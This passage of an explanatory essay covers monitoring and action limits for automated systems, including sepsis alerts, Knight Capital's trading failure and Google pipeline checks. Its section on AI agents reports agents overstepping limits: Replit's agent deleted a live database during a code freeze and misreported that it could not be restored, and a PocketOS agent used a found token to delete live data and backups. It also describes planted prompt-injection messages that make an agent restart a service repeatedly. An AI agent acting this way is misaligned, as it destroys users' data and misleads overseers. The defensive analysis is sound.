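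Liu also tried a safeguard that applied the correction only when the calibration error in the preceding hours exceeded a threshold. The safeguard was tuned on the first round, and its average error on the second was 0.82 points, compared with 0.81 for always applying isotonic regression and 0.83 for never correcting. Always applying Platt scaling gave 0.75, although it had been the weaker method in the first round. Recent calibration error was a poor guide to the error on the following day.

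At Microsoft, by contrast, a curve fitted on one earlier week kept working through a 20-day test. The results probably differ because the biases had different sources. At Microsoft a filter kept pushing the error in the same direction, and a week of data includes every hour of the day and every day of the week. The Avazu models had smaller errors that changed sign from one day to the next. Automatic correction suits a persistent bias, and an engineer can check for persistence beforehand by fitting the correction on past periods and scoring it on the days that followed. Ten days of data from one company are weak evidence for any particular number of hours, and Liu's two rounds share most of their days.

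The stakes in the Avazu experiment were also low. In a simulated auction, the corrections changed profit by between −0.21% and +0.26%. Small errors are cheap when the winner pays the second-highest price. Suppose an impression is worth $v$ and the bidder offers $v+\delta$ by mistake. The mistake matters only if the best competing price $m$ lies between the two, and the loss is then $m-v$. If $g$ is the probability density of competing prices near $v$, the expected loss is about

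$$\int_v^{v+\delta}(m-v)\,g\,dm=\frac{g\,\delta^2}{2},$$

so halving the error removes three-quarters of the loss. A calibration error of one percentage point, as in Liu's data, costs very little by this reckoning, and one of eight points, as at Microsoft, would cost about 64 times as much in the same auction. The simulation did not cover budgeting software or minimum prices, which use the probabilities directly and may be less forgiving.

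## Sepsis alerts: watching how often a system acts

Unlike a click on an ad, a case of sepsis can take a hospital days to confirm, and whether it counts as sepsis depends on the definition the hospital uses. But the hospital can count a sepsis model's alerts as they appear, so the number of alerts is a natural choice for an action limit. In spring 2020, COVID-19 changed the mix of hospital patients within a few weeks, and data from 24 US hospitals show when different limits would have raised an alarm.

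Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which the body damages its own organs. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports that sepsis causes about 1.7 million adult hospital stays a year in the United States, and cites evidence linking each hour of delay in treatment to a 4% increase in mortality.

Their results also show why prediction bias is hard to measure here. They applied three widely used definitions of sepsis to the same 198,494 hospital visits and found it in 1.2%, 2.0% and 2.9% of them. A model with an average prediction of 2% would be too high by the first definition, about right by the second and too low by the third. Treatment also makes bias harder to measure. As Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) point out in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, if a doctor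 responds to an alert and prevents the sepsis, the alert looks like a false alarm in the records.

### The Epic Sepsis Model and its threshold

Epic Systems, which makes medical records software, released the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The original version is a logistic regression, the same method that advertisers use to predict clicks. Every 15 minutes, it combines a patient's vital signs, laboratory results and other records into a score from 0 to 100. Staff get an alert when the score reaches the hospital's chosen threshold.

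The University of Michigan's hospital used an alert threshold of 6. Karandeep Singh, who heads the hospital's clinical intelligence committee, explained in Piatek's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* that the score is meant to be the percentage chance of sepsis in the next six hours. So even if the scores were perfectly calibrated, 94 of every 100 patients with a score of 6 would not develop sepsis in that time. Hospitals accept many false alerts because missing a case can be fatal, but with a low threshold, a modest rise in scores can push many more patients over it.

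Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient. Nurses had reported that alerts had risen to levels that, in Singh's words, "felt untenable". Frequent alerts take time from other work, and staff who see too many false ones may start to ignore them. MedCity News' *Popular sepsis prediction model works ‘substantially worse’ than claimed, researchers find* gives an example from Anand Habib, a doctor in San Francisco. One of his patients had a lung disease that caused breathlessness and a fast heartbeat, and the software warned of possible sepsis two or three times a day. Habib thought the repeated warnings made nurses worry that they were failing the patient.

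### Alerts at 24 hospitals

Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, examined whether alerts had increased as the nurses reported, and whether other hospitals had seen the same rise. They collected the model's scores from four health systems, based in Michigan, New York, Massachusetts and Missouri, between November 2019 and April 2020. They applied a threshold of 6 at every hospital and counted at most one alert per patient per day. Because the virus reached the hospitals at different times, they aligned the records by the date of the first COVID-19 case (day 0).

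They compared the week beginning 21 days before the first case with the week beginning 21 days after it. The number of patients in hospital fell by 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634, as hospitals cancelled planned surgery. Daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363. The share of patients with an alert on a given day therefore rose from 9% to 21%. This share generally rose at the larger hospitals and varied more at the smaller ones.

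We can use the study's weekly figures to work out when different alarms would have fired. The last two columns below show each week's figures divided by those for day −21.

| Week beginning | Patients | Alerts per day | Share with an alert | Alerts relative to baseline | Share relative to baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day −21 | 10,159 | 953 | 9.4% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Day 0 | 9,830 | 921 | 9.4% | 0.97 | 1.00 |
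| Day 7 | 8,593 | 911 | 10.6% | 0.96 | 1.13 |
| Day 14 | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15.2% | 1.09 | 1.62 |
| Day 21 | 6,634 | 1,363 | 20.5% | 1.43 | 2.19 |
| Day 28 | 6,475 | 1,478 | 22.8% | 1.55 | 2.43 |
| Day 35 | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23.0% | 1.58 | 2.45 |

### Counting alerts or dividing by patients

Suppose a hospital group wants an alarm when alerts double. An alarm on the daily count has a limit of 1,906 and never fires, because the count peaks at 1,504. An alarm on the share of patients with an alert has a limit of 18.8% and fires in the week of day 21. With limits at 1.5 times the baseline, both alarms fire, but the share passes its limit of 14.1% in the week of day 14, while the count doesn't pass its limit of 1,430 until the week of day 28.

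The count responds late because it is the product of two numbers that moved in opposite directions. Between day −21 and day 21, the number of patients was multiplied by 0.65 and the share with an alert by 2.19, and

$$0.65\times 2.19\approx 1.43.$$

The hospital had fewer patients, so the daily count of alerts hid much of the change in how often the model flagged a patient. In the week of day 7, the count was below its baseline, although the share of patients flagged had already begun to rise.

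At Michigan, the share alarm at 1.5 times the baseline would have sounded around day 21, because a weekly average is complete only when the week ends. That was the start of the week in which Michigan paused its alerts. The count alarm would have sounded two weeks later, around day 35, at least a week after the pause. These dates come from the pooled figures for all 24 hospitals, and Michigan's own figures might have crossed the limits earlier or later. Even so, the nurses complained about as early as a fairly sensitive alarm would have sounded.

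A tighter limit could have given more warning. In the eight weeks before the first case, the share varied only between 8.5% and 9.6%. A limit three standard deviations above the average for those weeks would be about 10.3%, and the share passed that in the week of day 7. The same rule would set a limit of about 1,047 for the count, which was just under that in the week of day 14 and passed it a week later. But eight weeks is a short baseline, and the share might also exceed 10.3% in an ordinary holiday week, when hospitals postpone surgery and healthier patients go home.

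Dividing by the number of patients can cause a false alarm. If all the patients who disappeared from the wards between day −21 and day 21 had been healthy enough never to trigger an alert, and nothing else had changed, the remaining 6,634 patients would still have produced 953 alerts a day. The share would then have been 14.4%, enough to trigger the alarm at 1.5 times the baseline. An engineer who looked only at the share might suspect a fault in the model when the hospital had only cancelled some operations. The alert count helps here, because cancellations alone cannot explain 410 additional alerts a day.

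Measuring the burden on nurses requires dividing alerts by the number of nurses on duty, which the study did not record. If staffing had stayed the same, alerts per nurse would have risen by 43%. If staffing had fallen in proportion to the number of patients, alerts per nurse would have more than doubled, from about one every two days to one a day for a nurse with five patients. Nurses could have been interrupted more often than this, because the study counted at most one alert per patient per day.

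Hospitals do have a practical reason to monitor raw counts. Kassakian, Yackel and colleagues (2017), in *Clinical decisions support malfunctions in a commercial electronic health record*, checked five years of alerts from 226 rules at a hospital in Oregon. These were hand-written rules, such as a reminder to record the height of cancer patients, not learned models. Each rule applied to a different group of patients, so calculating 226 denominators would have taken a lot of effort. The researchers used counts instead, assuming that the number of eligible patients varied by less than 20%. That was reasonable in normal years, but in spring 2020 the total number of patients at the 24 hospitals fell by 35%.

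### More alerts, but were they wrong?

A rise in alerts can mean that a model has become less accurate or that more patients are in danger. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) favored the first explanation in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that Michigan had to deactivate the model because of "spurious alerting", and that the pandemic had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis, which would be concept drift.

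The 24-hospital study does not establish this, though it is plausible. (Singh is an author of both publications.) Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy, and they say only that dataset shift could have caused the rise. They attribute the higher share of patients with alerts to cancelled surgery and to the remaining patients being sicker. More than a quarter of patients hospitalised with COVID-19 in the first wave needed intensive care or died, so many of the additional alerts may have been for people in danger. The alerts could still have been unhelpful, because hospitals had designed their response to them for bacterial infections.

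To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to know how many flagged patients developed sepsis before and after the virus arrived. Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more people with several illnesses, which is indirect evidence that the mix of patients matters. But a comparison between hospitals cannot show how much accuracy changed within one hospital during a few weeks in 2020.

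The model was already performing poorly at Michigan before the pandemic. In a separate validation of 38,455 hospital stays there between December 2018 and October 2019, it sent alerts in 18% of stays yet missed 67% of sepsis cases. Only about 12% of the stays with an alert involved sepsis. Of the 2,552 sepsis cases, the model flagged only 183 in which the patient had not received antibiotics in time. The 18% is not directly comparable with the 9% in the later study, because a patient has many more chances to trigger an alert during a week-long stay than on a single day.

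The validation also measured the area under the curve, the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would give 50%. The researchers found 63%, whereas Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* gives Epic's range as 76% to 83%. Epic had defined the onset of sepsis as when a clinician intervened, so its model learned to recognise cases that clinicians had already spotted. According to MedCity News, Epic replied that the researchers had not allowed for the fine-tuning that hospitals should do before using the model.

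Later work at Michigan on 77,000 patients supports the concern about timing. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* reports an area under the curve of 87% when the researchers included predictions from the whole hospital stay. This fell to 62% when they used only predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53% for those made before a doctor ordered a blood culture. The model probably drew on signs that doctors already suspected sepsis, such as tests and antibiotics.

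None of this would have triggered an action limit based on the usual alert rate, which was steady at around 9% across the 24 hospitals in the eight weeks before the pandemic. An action limit detects departures from normal behaviour, so it can miss a model that has performed poorly from the start. A hospital therefore needs to validate a model on its own patients before using the alert rate to monitor it.

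### The newer version

Epic released a second version in 2022, which combines many decision trees and can be tuned to each hospital's patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. All four, including Michigan, had used alerts from the original version until they switched, so Michigan must have resumed its alerts after pausing them in 2020. The new version did better at every site, with an area under the curve between 82% and 92%.

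It still produces many false alerts. When Wong and colleagues set the threshold at each site to catch 60% of sepsis cases, staff would have had to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within 12 hours. That threshold was a score of 14 at Michigan and 35 at MetroHealth, a hospital in Cleveland. The accuracy figures for the two sites imply that the model would flag about 19% of visits at Michigan and 5% at MetroHealth. Each hospital needs its own baseline, because an alarm set at 10% of visits would always be on at Michigan but would not go off at MetroHealth until the rate had doubled.

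The number of false alerts per true alert also depends on whether evaluators count hospital stays or hourly scores. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, evaluated an untuned copy of the new version on 31,951 hospital stays in the Boston area. They found six false alerts for every true one when they judged each stay by its highest relevant score, and 24 when they checked the scores every hour and asked whether sepsis followed within eight hours. The hourly figure is closer to what a nurse experiences, although it can count one long spell of high scores many times.

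Muting further alerts for a while after each one can bring a hospital's alert rate back under a limit, but it can also make the warnings less useful. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the area under the curve fell from 62% to 53%. They think early false alerts suppressed later alerts that would have come closer to the onset of sepsis.

Epic argues that hospitals should compare its model with the alternatives. In Healthcare IT News' *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*, the company's nursing director says the model alerted for 27% fewer patients than a common checklist of sepsis signs, and that a Colorado health system had 19% fewer alerts with the model than with another scoring method. This is a fair point about workload, because a hospital that switches off the model may go back to a simpler rule that interrupts nurses even more often.

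### Sudden rises and silent failures

Mayo Clinic had a surge in alerts in 2023 like the one at Michigan, although the alerts came from a rule rather than a learned model. Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, reviewed about 1,500 kinds of pop-up alert. One kind, which warned staff that a patient's isolation precautions did not match their infection, rose sharply in April. Technical staff found no error in its logic and no change to the software. The team then interviewed people who used the alert and learned that the rise came around the time Mayo stopped requiring everyone to wear masks.

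Mayo also tracked how often staff dismissed each alert without acting on it. For the eight alerts that caused the most dismissals at a steady rate, staff dismissed 95%, compared with about 75% for most others. Unlike the alert rate, the dismissal rate shows whether staff find the alerts useful. But it is an imperfect guide to accuracy, because a busy nurse may dismiss a correct alert, and several of the most dismissed alerts existed to meet regulations.

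An upper limit on alerts also misses rules that send too few. In Oregon, Kassakian and colleagues confirmed four malfunctions among the 226 rules, and in three of them the alerts had stopped or nearly stopped. Alerts about a blood thinner fell from at least 60 a month to fewer than 10 after pharmacists updated a list of medicines. The reminder to record cancer patients' height stopped when the hospital closed the department code it was tied to. A flu vaccination alert stayed off for two winters because the analyst who normally switched it back on was on leave.

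Neither staff nor analysts had noticed any of the four faults before the study. Nurses will complain about too many alerts, but they have little reason to notice one that never appears, so a lower limit on how often an alert fires may be even more useful than an upper one. Automated checks for both limits can produce so many warnings that they wear out the people who maintain the alerts, just as the alerts wear out nurses. Standard statistical limits flagged 62 of the 154 rules to which the team could apply them, and only 18 of those 62 had looked unusual to an expert who inspected the charts.

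## Knight Capital: limits on what a system may do

A hospital has days to find out why sepsis alerts have passed a limit, but a faulty trading system can cripple its owner within an hour, so a limit that only raises an alarm may not stop it in time. On 1 August 2012, a 45-minute malfunction cost the American stockbroker Knight Capital more than $460 million. The firm had limits, and senior staff could see the unwanted positions growing, but the limits were not connected to the software sending the orders.

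*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what happened, according to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

### One server out of eight

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Its order router took in customers' orders, called parent orders, and split them into smaller child orders for the exchanges. On 1 August the New York Stock Exchange was due to open a new programme for small investors' orders, and Knight wrote new router code for it. The code was meant to replace Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. It also reused Power Peg's flag, a yes-or-no marker on an order. A "yes" had once activated Power Peg and would now activate the new code.

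Power Peg originally counted the shares traded for each parent order and stopped when the order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved that counter to another part of the router and did not retest Power Peg. From then on, if activated, Power Peg would keep sending child orders after the parent order was complete.

Knight installed the new code in stages from 27 July, and a technician missed one of the eight servers. The firm had no written procedure requiring a second person to check the installation, and nobody noticed the mistake. Staged installation helps engineers catch faults in new code, but this fault was on the server that hadn't received the new code.

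At about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system began sending a group of staff emails that named the router and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

Once the market opened, seven servers handled the new orders correctly, while the eighth ran Power Peg. Another part of Knight's system registered that the parent orders were complete, but that information never reached the router. Staff looked for the cause while the router kept trading. In one attempt at a fix, they removed the new code from the seven working servers. Engineers return to an earlier version because they believe it works, but this one contained the fault, so orders with the flag activated Power Peg on those servers too.

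Power Peg processed 212 parent orders, which led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or nearly 19,000 trades per parent order. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of the trading, and the price moved by more than 10%.

### Why a paper on machine learning cites Knight

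Knight's router followed rules that programmers had written and was not a learned system. Sculley and colleagues mention the case in a passage about old code, not in their paragraph on action limits. They warn that teams often test an idea by adding a branch to software already in use, and that forgotten branches accumulate until nobody can test all the ways they might interact. They give Knight's loss as $465 million and attribute it to "obsolete experimental codepaths", although the SEC describes Power Peg as a retired function, not an experiment.

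The case is at least as useful an example of missing action limits. A limit applies to a system's outputs, so it works the same way whether a model or a handwritten rule made the decision.

### Checking orders before they leave

The SEC adopted its market access rule in November 2010, and brokers had to start complying in July 2011, a year before Knight's loss. The rule, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), covers brokers that trade directly on an exchange. They must reject any order that would take a customer, or the firm itself, over a preset credit or capital threshold. They must also reject orders that look like duplicates or that fall outside set ranges for price and size, either singly or over a short period. The chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply.

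SEC staff explained in *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) that if any electronic system helps to carry out a trade, software must do the checks beforehand. A person may do them only if people handle the order by hand throughout. The rule doesn't specify dollar amounts. Each firm chooses its own thresholds, but it should be ready to show why it chose them, how they limit its exposure, and how it checks that they are still suitable.

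Knight had several controls, and each had a gap.

| Control at Knight | Why it did not stop the orders |
|---|---|
| Checks for erroneous orders before they reached the router | The router itself produced the excess orders |
| A cap on how far an order's price could be from the market price | It did not cover orders received before the opening for the opening auction, which included the 212 |
| Position limits for some trading groups | They ignored orders that Knight had sent but not yet completed |
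| A $2 million limit on the account where the unmatched trades collected | Knight had not linked it to any automatic control |
| A screen showing the firm's positions | It sent no alerts, did not show the limits, and fell behind when trading was heavy |

Knight's unwanted positions totalled $6.65 billion after 45 minutes, growing by an average of about $2.5 million a second. At that pace, enforcing the $2 million limit would have stopped the router in about a second. A firm-wide limit would have had to be much higher, but even one of $500 million would have taken effect in under three and a half minutes. If losses grew in proportion to the positions, Knight would have lost about $35 million by then.

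The SEC also suggested comparing the orders leaving the router with those entering it, a check that needs no estimate of normal trading. If a customer asks for 1,000 shares, the router should never buy 1,500. This check could have caught the fault on the first parent order. A limit on the size of each order probably would not have helped, because the trades averaged only about 100 shares. Learned systems seldom have a rule as firm as the one relating the router's outgoing orders to its incoming ones, so their operators usually have to rely on estimates of normal behaviour.

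Some strategies in one of Knight's trading groups already shut down automatically when they reached a loss limit. The firm also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its desks accidentally used leftover test data to quote prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system without checking whether its other systems needed better controls. The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million settlement over the 2012 failure, its first enforcement action under the rule.

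### Choosing a limit and enforcing it

A hypothetical program that bids for advertising space normally spends $10,000 an hour and has never spent more than $18,000, so its owners set a limit of $30,000 in any one hour. If a fault makes it spend $1,000,000 an hour, it reaches the limit in 108 seconds. If the program stops automatically at that point, the fault costs no more than $30,000. If the limit only alerts a person, who takes 30 minutes to respond, the program spends another $500,000.

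More generally, if $L$ is the limit, $r$ the rate of spending during the fault and $d$ the delay before somebody or something stops it, the total is

$$L + r\,d = \$30{,}000 + \$1{,}000{,}000 \times 0.5 = \$530{,}000.$$

Lowering the limit to $20,000 would save $10,000, while responding one minute sooner would save almost $17,000. For a fast fault, the exact limit matters much less than the delay in responding. The owners can therefore set the limit high enough that it rarely stops normal bidding, as long as the software enforces it.

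A fault that doubles normal spending, to $20,000 an hour, stays below the limit unless it coincides with a busy period. It wastes $10,000 an hour, so after 50 hours it has wasted $500,000, as much as the half-hour delay. A limit of $19,000 would catch it, but that is only $1,000 above the busiest hour so far. A successful sale could then stop the bidding when nothing was wrong.

A daily limit helps somewhat, because busy and quiet hours partly cancel out and daily spending usually varies less in proportion than hourly spending. If a normal day costs $240,000 and the daily limit is $350,000, doubled spending reaches the limit after 17.5 hours, when $175,000 has been wasted. The owners could also set a lower hourly limit that alerts a person without stopping anything. If the cause is a model that predicts too many clicks, comparing its predictions with the observed click rate should reveal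 the problem much sooner than either limit.

The software also has to count money it has committed but not yet spent. Suppose it has spent $29,000 this hour and is waiting for the results of 2,000 bids of $5 each. If it wins them all, it will have spent $39,000. Knight's position limits left out the equivalent, which was orders still waiting to trade.

### Limits per action, per customer and in total

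A limit on total spending can miss a serious fault that affects only one bid or one customer. Suppose the software bids for 200 advertisers, who each spend about $50 an hour.

A limit of $20 on each bid blocks a $5 bid that a misplaced decimal point has turned into $500. Such a mistake would barely change the hourly total. A limit for each advertiser catches a fault that affects only that advertiser. One advertiser's spending varies more than the total, so the owners might allow $500 an hour, ten times the normal amount. If a fault makes the software spend $5,000 an hour for one advertiser, total spending is only about $15,000 an hour, but the advertiser's limit stops the spending after six minutes.

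The total limit is still necessary. If a fault raises every advertiser's spending to $400 an hour, each stays below $500, but together they spend $80,000 an hour. The total limit stops the spending after about 22 minutes. The market access rule requires limits at all three levels for the same reason, since an order can be acceptable by itself and still be one of millions that the firm cannot afford together.

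### One act that cannot be undone

Limits on volume work well if each action can do only a little damage. If no action can cause a loss of more than $s$, a cap of $N$ actions limits the total loss to $N s$. For example, 1,500 bids of at most $20 each cannot cost more than $30,000. But if a single action can destroy everything of value, the cap offers no protection, because it allows at least one action.

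AI agents, which are AI models with tools for tasks such as running code or sending messages, can take actions of this kind. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the business software community SaaStr, was building an app with a coding agent from the company Replit. According to Fortune (2025), the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, meaning the agent was not supposed to change anything. SaaStr adds that he had given it eleven warnings in capital letters.

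The agent ran the destructive commands after its database queries returned no results. It then told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but he recovered it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said in a statement quoted by The Stack that the company had backups and that users could restore a whole project with one click.

No workable cap on the number of commands would have prevented the deletion, because a coding agent runs many commands in normal use and only a few are enough to erase a database. A cap on the number of records deleted might have worked. TechRadar's *Do not let programs run commands on your machine* reports an allegation that another coding agent, Claude Code, deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds. If it deleted them as a single folder, that would have counted as only one command. A limit of 1,000 deleted files would have stopped it after about two seconds. But some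 damage is hard to count this way, such as an email that reveals a password.

Nothing enforced Lemkin's code freeze, which was also the flaw in Knight's $2 million limit. The agent used one database for both development and live data, and could still change it during the freeze.

### What Replit changed

Within days, Replit began giving each app separate databases for development and live data. It also improved its tools for restoring earlier versions, gave the agent access to Replit's documentation, and announced a mode that let users plan with the agent without it changing anything. SaaStr welcomed the changes but doubted that the planning mode would enforce a code freeze.

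According to Replit's documentation as of December 2026, the agent cannot modify the live database and reads only a copy of it. If a user deletes an entire live database by mistake, Replit can recover it for up to seven days afterward.

The agent can still affect live data indirectly. If it deletes a column from the development database, Replit applies that change to the live database when the user publishes the app. Replit first flags changes that could remove data, lets the user test them on a copy, and waits for approval. The user has to read the warning carefully, because if someone renames a column and doesn't confirm that it is a rename, the data in it is lost. The separation covers only the live database that Replit manages. An app can use an outside database instead, and the agent may be able to reach it with the login details stored in the project.

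Stored login details can defeat this kind of separation between testing and live use. *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026) describes an April 2026 incident at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. A coding agent working in a test environment ran into a problem with its login details. It searched for other credentials, found an access token in an unrelated file, and used it to delete the company's live database and the backups. Thirty hours later, the founder was still trying to restore service. A company therefore also has to restrict what each token can do and keep some backups where the agent's credentials do not work.

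### Required approvals in 2026

The usual safeguard for irreversible actions is to require a person's approval first. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found approval prompts in 15 agent systems in commercial use. Most of them require approval for each command or each call to an outside service.

Asking so often can make the prompts less effective, because people start to click "approve" by reflex. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) calls this "approval fatigue" and recommends sorting actions by how much harm they could do and whether they are reversible. Software would then block the most dangerous actions, allow the safest ones, and ask a person about the rest.

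Data from Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, suggest that asking for approval only before irreversible actions could greatly reduce the number of prompts. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the company analysed nearly a million actions by its customers' agents and judged only 0.8% to be irreversible. An agent that asked only before those would interrupt a person about once every 125 actions. About 80% of the actions came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required approvals. The percentages are estimates by an AI model that saw each action in isolation, and they cover only one company's models.

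Claude Code asks for approval of each action by default, but new users let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and those who have used it for 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. Anthropic points out that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, which suggests that they are still watching. Watching and interrupting is a reasonable way to supervise a long task that is going in the wrong direction, but it offers little protection against a deletion that takes a second.

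*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) proposes different permissions for different environments. An agent could read live data freely and change it with approval, but the system would block all deletions. Blocking them has an advantage over asking for approval, because nobody can approve a deletion by reflex. In development, the agent would need approval only for deletions.

### Spending caps for agents

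*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) proposes that an agent must ask a person before taking an action that is irreversible, costs more than a set budget, or has too low an estimated chance of success. Someone other than the agent should decide which actions are irreversible, because agents can misjudge this, as Replit's agent did when it was wrong about whether its own deletion could be undone.

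*Think Before You Act* (2026) proposes rules for an agent that buys supplies for a business. A person must approve any order above $10,000 and any irreversible action. The paper counts purchase orders as irreversible, so the $10,000 threshold seems to add little. But with only that threshold, the agent could place ten orders of $9,000 and spend $90,000 without approval. In purchasing, as in trading, a system that limits the size of each order should also limit the total.

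*RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) tests a system that turns a user's request into firm limits, such as no more than $200 per transfer or three emails in total, and blocks any action that would break them. The system also learns from past runs of similar tasks how many actions an agent normally takes. It is meant to stop attackers who hide instructions in web pages or files that the agent reads. In one example, which resembles Knight's failure, a planted message makes an agent restart a service repeatedly. The agent has permission for each restart, but together the restarts keep the service offline.

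On the hardest of four test sets, the share of successful attacks fell from 38.7% to 16.5%, and the agent completed at least as many of its tasks as before. The system also restricts which tools an agent may use, so this result does not show how much the volume limits contributed.

Those limits are fairly lenient. For each of three measures, including the number of actions, the threshold is the level that 95% of normal runs stay below, so between 5% and 15% of normal runs would exceed at least one threshold. To avoid stopping legitimate work, the system holds the action and prompts the agent to reconsider, then raises the threshold by 50%. After four such interruptions the threshold is about five times its original level, so an agent that keeps trying can still do a lot of damage unless it breaks one of the firm limits.

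## Google's pipelines: checking the data that other teams supply

Action limits apply to a system's outputs, but many faults begin in its input data, which often comes from other teams. Engineers at Google have studied what breaks in such systems and drawn up checks to catch bad data before a model uses it.

### What broke in one large pipeline

A machine learning pipeline is a chain of programs that collects data, turns it into features, trains a model, checks it and puts it into use. In *How ML Breaks*, Papasian and Underwood (2020) looked for the causes of outages in one of Google's largest and oldest pipelines. Most outages had little to do with machine learning and more to do with the pipeline being a distributed system, which spreads its work over many computers.

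The numbers come from later accounts of their talk. Lecture notes for a Stanford course, *Data Distribution Shifts and Monitoring* (2022), give 96 outages, of which 60, or 62.5%, had causes not directly related to machine learning. McGlohon, a colleague at Google, says in *Demystifying ML in Production* that 30% were "inherent to ML" and 40% "inherent to distributed systems". The accounts agree if "inherent to ML" is a little narrower than "directly related to machine learning", since 30% of 96 is about 29 outages and the lecture notes leave 36 in the latter category. McGlohon's two percentages need not add up to 100, because Papasian and Underwood sorted the outages twice, once by whether they involved machine learning and once by whether they involved distributed computing. At least 30% of the outages must have involved neither.

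A decade is a better figure for the span of the outages than the 15 years that both later accounts give. The talk's subtitle is "A Decade of Outages for One Large ML Pipeline", and the abstract uses "almost 15 years" for Google's experience of running such pipelines.

According to the lecture notes, most of the 60 outages came from errors in scheduling software or in handling data, such as joining two sources incorrectly. An engineer can repair a bad join without knowing any machine learning, but the model receives wrong features until the join is fixed. Checks on incoming data are therefore useful for many of the faults that Papasian and Underwood counted as ordinary.

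The percentages cover only outages that somebody noticed and wrote up. Underwood (2021), in *Nothing to Recommend It*, notes that model quality is hard to monitor and that people outside the company often detect incidents first. A model that gets slightly worse for months may never be recorded as an outage, so the true share of machine learning faults could be higher than 30% or 40%.

### 28 tests and 36 teams

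*The ML Test Score* (Breck, Cai and colleagues, 2017) turned Google's experience into a rubric of 28 tests, seven each for data, model development, infrastructure and monitoring. A team gets half a point for running a test by hand and documenting the result, and a full point for running it automatically and repeatedly. Its final score is the lowest of its four group totals, so a team with 6 points for infrastructure and none for monitoring scores zero. The rubric describes a system with that score as "more of a research project" than a finished product.

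They interviewed 36 teams across Google and found that no more than 80% of them used any one test, although at least half the teams had started on most of the tests. One team discovered during its interview that the thousand-line file of code producing its features had no tests.

Breck and colleagues call the comparison of features in training and in live use "perhaps the most important and least implemented test", though in their next sentence they say only that it is one of the least implemented. Differences between training and live features had caused problems for many teams, but the check is difficult to build.

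Several teams said at first that they did not need to check their data, because it came from a much larger service whose engineers would find any problem. That offers some protection, but the larger team checks for what it needs. It might accept the loss of 1% of its records, for example, and those could include every record from the one country that a smaller team's model serves. Other teams relied on the larger system that delivered their predictions to users to catch problems. But if a model supplies 1% of such a system's results, its complete failure can change the system's totals by only about 1%.

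The interviews cover one company in 2017. The paper does not test whether teams with higher scores had fewer outages, so the argument for each check is based on the faults it can catch.

### Four checks on incoming data

The checks have to be automatic because models change so often. *Production Machine Learning Pipelines* (Xin, Miao and colleagues, 2021) studied 3,000 pipelines at Google over four months and found that each one updated its models seven times a day on average. At that rate, bad data can get into a new model within three and a half hours.

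A schema lists what each feature should look like, including its type, its range and how many values may be missing. Breck and colleagues give the example that an adult's height should be between one and ten feet. Engineers usually start from statistics of the training data and adjust them using what they know about the subject. A fault already present in the training data can then become part of the schema, so Breck and colleagues suggest that engineers may do better to write down their expectations before looking at the data. Software compares each new batch with the schema and raises an alarm if too many values break it. In some of the pipelines that Xin and colleagues describe, a failed check also blocks the steps that follow, including training.

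A freshness check measures the age of the data. Suppose a shop's model uses a table of its 100 most popular products. If the program that rebuilds the table stops, the old table remains and every value still satisfies the schema. The check should use the time of the newest sale in the table rather than the file's date, because a program can copy old data into a new file. Breck and colleagues recommend measuring age at every stage of the pipeline, which also shows engineers where the data stopped updating.

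Volume checks count the rows. If one of 24 hourly files is missing, the daily total falls by about 4%, which may look like an ordinary slow day, so it helps to compare each hour with the same hour a week earlier. It also helps to count by slice, because a country that supplies 2% of the rows can disappear without much effect on the total. In Resilience in Action's *Oversize Coffee Mugs, SLOs, and ML with Todd Underwood*, Underwood described how a fraud model that loses most of its data on failed payments and customers' past fraud can predict hardly any fraud.

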